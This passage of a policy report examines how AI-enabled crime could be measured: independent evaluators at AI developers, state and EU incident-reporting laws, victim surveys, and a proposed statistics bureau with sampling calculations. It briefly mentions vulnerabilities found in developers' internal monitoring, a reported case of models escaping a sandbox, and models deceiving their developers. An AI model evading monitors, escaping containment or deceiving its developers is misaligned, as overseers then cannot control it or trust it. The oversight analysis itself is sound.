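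| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's funders | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Details still under discussion | Details still under discussion |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | METR's funders for METR; less clear for the others | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

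METR depends least on AI developers' money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly to pay for risk assessments and incident investigations. Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture is more like an ordinary contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has little to gain from alarming them.

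According to the headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), published in October, Anthropic would not be able to silence its evaluators. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a developer can remove even without a veto. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to take METR's word for what it showed.

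Redactions are not always this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The November assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which the company has an obvious commercial reason to keep secret. An investigation of a break-in might need fewer redactions, and those mainly to protect victims.

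Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued a month before the October announcement that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The article quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Bank supervisors also keep much of what they see confidential, but METR lacks the legal powers over Anthropic that they have over a bank.

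METR's record is somewhat reassuring. One of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, another tested OpenAI's with someone from Redwood Research, and METR reported new vulnerabilities in both systems. Developers also take a risk by giving outsiders access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

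Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins. Anthropic discovered the January incident while collecting transcripts to give to METR, before METR had reported any findings.

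## What an independent evidence base would need

Evaluators who work inside an AI developer can check its account of its own failures, but they can't find out how many organisations lost money last year to criminals who used AI. That requires information about the victims, most of whom have no connection with the developer. The flaws in the existing evidence suggest what a body would have to do to produce a reliable figure.

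### Seven requirements

1. *A fixed definition of AI involvement.* The definition has to apply to individual incidents and stay the same from year to year. The researchers behind the 80% ransomware figure labelled whole criminal groups instead.
2. *A known denominator.* Whoever publishes a count should state how many cases they examined and how many there were to examine. Anthropic analysed 832 banned accounts without saying how many it had banned.
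3. *Sampling that ignores novelty.* Chance should decide which cases to study, not how notable they are.
4. *Evidence that others can inspect.* ESET published file fingerprints for PromptLock, and the program's makers came forward within days.
5. *Victims who cannot pay.* A charity or a small shop needs the same chance of entering the sample as a bank.
6. *Declared interests.* Readers should learn who paid for the work, who supplied the data and who read the draft, and they should find this next to the headline figure.
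7. *Funding that does not depend on the finding.* The money should arrive before the results, and keep arriving if the results are dull.

A hand-picked set of cases cannot show how common AI-enabled crime is, even if every case is reported honestly. Measuring that rate has to start with a denominator and a sampling method.

### Incident-reporting laws

Compulsory reporting would take the choice of what to disclose away from companies. Three American states have passed such laws for developers of the most powerful models, and California's is the only one already in force. It sets a very high threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

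- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.

Under California's AI law, a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The dollar threshold is forty times what thieves took from Arup with a deepfaked video call. Anthropic described no harm on that scale from the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so the law would probably not have required a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that the law also did not require OpenAI to report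 the Hugging Face break-in. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

The public will see little of what developers report. Developers file through a confidential portal at the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and members of the public can file there too. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain the reports through a records request, and that even lawmakers may receive redacted versions. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary without names. If developers report only two or three incidents a year, the summary may have to omit nearly everything, because the details would identify the company.

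New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the law shares California's definition of catastrophic risk. Both states ask for the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The items do not include the number of victims or what evidence the developer has.

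Illinois followed in July with a law modelled largely on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It adds independent audits, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers must publish a redacted copy of each audit report. But the auditors assess whether a developer has complied with the law, so their reports won't show how often criminals misuse the developer's models.

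The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, with no billion-dollar minimum. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including deaths, serious property damage and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Separate duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring or medical devices, will not apply before December 2027. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, points out that much of the European data will be available only to regulators.

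All these laws make the developer report, but American rules for critical infrastructure, such as power, hospitals and banking, will make the victim report, which suits the study of crime much better. Under the 2022 statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, organisations must tell CISA about major incidents and ransom payments and preserve the relevant data. CISA must publish anonymised findings every quarter, tell congressional leaders each month how many reports it received, and look for ways to let academics use the data. If CISA believes an organisation failed to report, it can ask for information and then issue a subpoena. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives an estimate that 316,244 organisations would be covered by the proposed rule.

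The reporting duty has not started. On 10 November, Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule, due in October 2025, was still under review at the White House. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report. That month, CISA introduced a more detailed form with questions about malware, social engineering, hacking and insiders. The form describes activity using terms from MITRE's catalogue. Mascellino mentions no question about AI.

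| Regime | Deadline | Who receives the report | What becomes public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | In force |
| New York | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report from 2028 | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yearly report from 2029, redacted audits | Starts 1 January 2027 |
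| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office | Little | In force |
| US critical infrastructure | 72 hours, or 24 for ransom payments | CISA | Quarterly anonymised findings | Final rule pending |

The dates for the first New York and Illinois reports come from two secondary sources: an encyclopedia article called *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* and a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft.

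California's law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, including exaggerations, unless they spoke reasonably and in good faith. The ban would not cover an inflated count of ordinary fraud.

### Victim surveys and incident databases

Surveys reach victims who would never file a report. The British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey questions a random sample of businesses and charities every year, whether or not they buy security products. It publishes its questions and methods, and its taxpayer funding doesn't depend on the results. It comes closer to meeting the seven requirements than any other regular source on cybercrime.

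The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey is too small to measure how often AI is used in serious attacks. The 2025 edition covered 2,180 businesses and estimated that 1% had suffered a ransomware crime in the previous year, which means about 20 respondents. If AI had played a part in a tenth of those attacks, the sample would have included only about two such cases. Finding 400 ransomware victims would take some 40,000 interviews, and most of the victims couldn't say whether the attackers had used a model. A survey can estimate how many attacks there were, but investigators would have to examine the affected machines to look for evidence that AI was used.

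The survey's headline figures also need careful reading. The same edition found that 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack, but that figure includes businesses that received a phishing email even if it deceived no one.

The AI Incident Database depends on media coverage and public submissions, but its editors review each case and group all the coverage of an event under one entry, so ten articles about one vendor's claim don't look like ten incidents. Anyone can inspect the database for free.

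An incident reaches the database only if someone recognises it as an AI failure and reports it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* drew 1,130 incidents from the database, up to December 2024, and could link 320 of them to 47 of the AI vendors it studied. Most public incidents concerned harmful or false content, while the vendors and academic researchers were mainly concerned with technical flaws. Anyone can screenshot a chatbot's offensive answer, but the victim of an intrusion has no comparable evidence that a model wrote the malware.

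A rising number of entries in public incident databases is also hard to interpret, because more people use AI each year and more journalists write about it. Trout and colleagues plot incidents against usage to account for this, and discuss biases in both measures. They conclude that public databases are broad but lack detail, while developers have detailed logs of only their own systems.

The report calls for insurers to build a shared database, and suggests that NIST run a voluntary, anonymous one modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots tell NASA about near-accidents. The proposal would serve some of the report's contributors, who include insurance staff, because insurers need loss data to set prices, but it could still benefit everyone. An anonymous scheme would be good at revealing kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, but poor at measuring how common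 they are, because the people who choose to report are not a random sample. NASA warns readers of its own reports about this problem.

### A statistics bureau and a review board

In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators, officials and outside experts that Congress had set up, proposed a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. The bureau would set standard definitions for cybercrime, collect data on a schedule and publish the results whether or not they were interesting, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for employment. A Senate bill the next year would have required insurers and incident response firms to supply data, but Congress has not created the bureau.

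The bureau would help most with definitions and denominators, which individual companies have little reason to agree on. Under the 2021 plan, it would have relied on insurers and response firms, which know about the organisations that pay them. It would therefore have undercounted charities and activists, as vendors do, and would also have needed its own survey.

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 to investigate major incidents, much as accident investigators study air crashes. The board completed three reviews. Its members were government officials and people from industry, including employees of Google and Palo Alto Networks.

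The board's first two reviews produced findings that would have been of little use in a vendor's marketing. The first found that attackers had exploited a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, less than many experts had predicted. It added that vendors could offer only anecdotes about the extent of exploitation and that no authoritative source tracked it. The second found that Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers, had got into large companies by simple means.

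The third review showed that such a board can press a company to correct its public account of an incident. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. That September Microsoft explained how it thought the hackers had obtained the key, but it later realised it had no evidence for that explanation. It corrected its public statement in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board's deputy chair, who worked for Microsoft's competitor Google, took no part in the review.

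The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, so a company with more to hide might have refused. It also chose prominent cases, so its reviews could not show what was typical. It had no protection from the government that created it. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, and the board stopped partway through an investigation of Chinese intrusions into American telecoms companies.

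For AI threats, a bureau could measure how often something happens, and a board could establish whether it happened at all. The GTG-1002 case needed a board, because investigators with no stake in Anthropic could have read the conversations in confidence and reported whether 80 to 90% was a fair description. The ransomware claim was about frequency, so it needed a bureau.

### Measuring AI's part in ransomware

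Such a bureau could estimate the share of ransomware incidents in which AI played a material part with a simple calculation, but it would have to make several decisions first.

The bureau would need to define when AI played a material part in an attack, because California's law uses the phrase "materially contribute" without defining it. A workable rule is that it did if, without a generative model, the attackers would probably have failed or needed at least twice as many hours of skilled work, counting everything from preparation to the ransom demand. The Sophos case, in which an operator's agents built attack tools, would qualify if Sophos' estimate of the time saved is right, but using a chatbot to polish one email would not. The factor of two is arbitrary, so the bureau should also publish the share of incidents with any AI use. Researchers who prefer the looser definition could then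 use that figure, and nobody could switch between the two definitions unnoticed.

The *sampling frame* is the list from which cases are drawn at random. Criminals' own websites are a bad frame because they mostly name victims who refused to pay. Once CISA's reporting rule is in force, a better frame would combine all ransomware reports made to CISA over a year with complaints to the police and cases from free helplines, after removing duplicates. The police and helpline cases are needed because the rule would not cover most small businesses and charities. Victims who tell nobody would still be missing, but a survey could estimate how many there are.

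*The evidence.* Two examiners would grade each sampled incident separately, without seeing each other's conclusions:

| Grade | What the examiners have | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct record | Prompts or agent logs that belong to this attack | Counts as material if it meets the definition |
| Strong traces | Code or behaviour that both examiners find hard to explain without a model | Counts as material if it meets the definition |
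| Ruled out | Enough records to explain the attack without a material contribution from AI | Counts as not material |
| Cannot tell | Too few records, or only the word of a victim or attacker | Reported separately |

AI is easier to rule out when the definition of AI involvement requires that a model saved the attacker skilled work. Examiners can rarely prove that a criminal never used a chatbot. But if a stolen password and an old, widely sold ransomware kit explain the whole attack, a model could have saved the attacker little skilled work.

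The examiners also need testing. The bureau could take some incidents from before 2020, when criminals had no useful language models, remove the dates, and mix them in with the rest. The share of these that the examiners marked as AI attacks would be the false alarm rate. The 80% paper described two programs from 2017 as AI-powered, so it would have failed this test.

*The sample size.* For a random sample of *n* incidents and a true share *p*, the 95% margin of error is about

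1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With a sample of 400 incidents and a true share of 10%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400) = 1.96 × 0.015, or 2.9 percentage points. The bureau would expect to find about 40 cases, and its estimate would usually fall between 7% and 13%. The total number of incidents in the year hardly affects the margin, which would be 2.8 points for 4,000 incidents and 2.9 for 40,000.

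A sample of 400 could easily distinguish 10% from 80%, but it would be less useful for following trends. If the true share rose from 10% to 15% from one year's sample to the next, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points, so the bureau could only just detect the rise. Halving that margin would require sampling four times as many incidents.

Incidents that examiners cannot classify create much more uncertainty than chance does. Suppose examiners find that AI played a material part in 28 of the 400 incidents, rule it out in 252 and cannot tell in the other 120. The AI share of the 280 classified incidents is 10%. The share of all 400 would be 7% if none of the unclear cases involved AI and 37% if all of them did. A bureau that published only "10%, plus or minus 3 points" would leave out most of the uncertainty. It should publish all three counts and focus on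 reducing the number of unclear cases.

The work would be cheap by the industry's standards. If two examiners each spent three days on every incident, 400 incidents would take 2,400 working days, or about eleven people for a year. At $250,000 per person, including overheads, that comes to less than $3 million. This estimate is rough and excludes the cost of collecting the evidence, but SentinelOne spends more than 170 times as much on sales and marketing each year.

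### Objections and what answering them would cost

Much of the evidence is held only by companies. Examiners could send developers the server addresses, times and fragments of malicious code from each sampled attack and ask them to search their logs. Examiners would need either a legal power to require this or an agreement like the ones evaluators now have with Anthropic and OpenAI. They would have to send the requests quickly, before developers delete old conversations. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because a search broad enough to find a criminal will also turn up innocent users, so a court or privacy regulator should approve its scope. Developers would find no trace of criminals who ran open models, so some incidents would stay in the "cannot tell" group however much anyone spent.

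Whether publication helps attackers depends on what the bureau publishes. Reporting that AI played a material part in 28 of 400 incidents doesn't help a criminal, but publishing prompts or unfixed flaws might. Examiners could withhold those details for a time and immediately publish a hash of them, as Anthropic did with its undisclosed flaws. Until the details were released, the public would have to trust the examiners.

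Collecting the evidence in one place also creates a target for hackers. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes companies' fears that CISA's reports would do the same by gathering details of many organisations' systems and unfixed weaknesses. The bureau could reduce that risk by examining evidence where it is already held and keeping only the grades, but this would take longer and make old decisions harder for outsiders to check.

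Governments have their own interests, and they can abolish a body that embarrasses them. A statistics bureau would be harder to close than an advisory board, but it could still come under pressure. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics within hours of a weak jobs report. Fixed terms, funding for several years and publication dates announced in advance would help. So would giving universities in more than one country anonymised copies of the data so that they could repeat the analysis. The main drawback for ministers would be losing control over when bad news comes out. Some work would also have to be duplicated, since a second analysis is only useful if different people do it.

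Companies may also obey a reporting law while saying as little as possible. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form with 23 open questions that American state and local governments ask AI vendors to complete. They analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Vendors often treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation, and many answers lacked the detail on testing and design that officials needed. The coalition of governments behind the form mostly checked whether vendors had answered every question, not whether the answers were accurate. These forms are voluntary and often public, so companies might answer more fully if the law required them to report confidentially. But if the law requires "a short and plain statement", companies will probably provide no more than that.

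Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary schemes will ever get developers to report near-misses that could hurt their reputations, and note that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. It would help to ask specific questions, such as how many accounts and victims an incident involved, and to audit a random selection of the replies. Employees are another check, and California protects developers' risk and safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of its law. But late amendments removed contractors from that protection, even though contractors build some of the test environments.

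More thorough reporting would be expensive. In 2024, CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cost $2.6 billion over eleven years, split fairly evenly between industry and the federal government. Companies told CISA that broad definitions would also bring it too many reports of little value, according to Fein and colleagues. For statistics, a short report from every victim and a full examination of a few hundred picked at random would be more useful than a long report from everyone. It would also be cheaper, but the organisations selected would bear far more of the burden than the rest, and the law would have to require them to cooperate. Otherwise, those with the most embarrassing incidents would probably refuse, and the sample would no longer be random.
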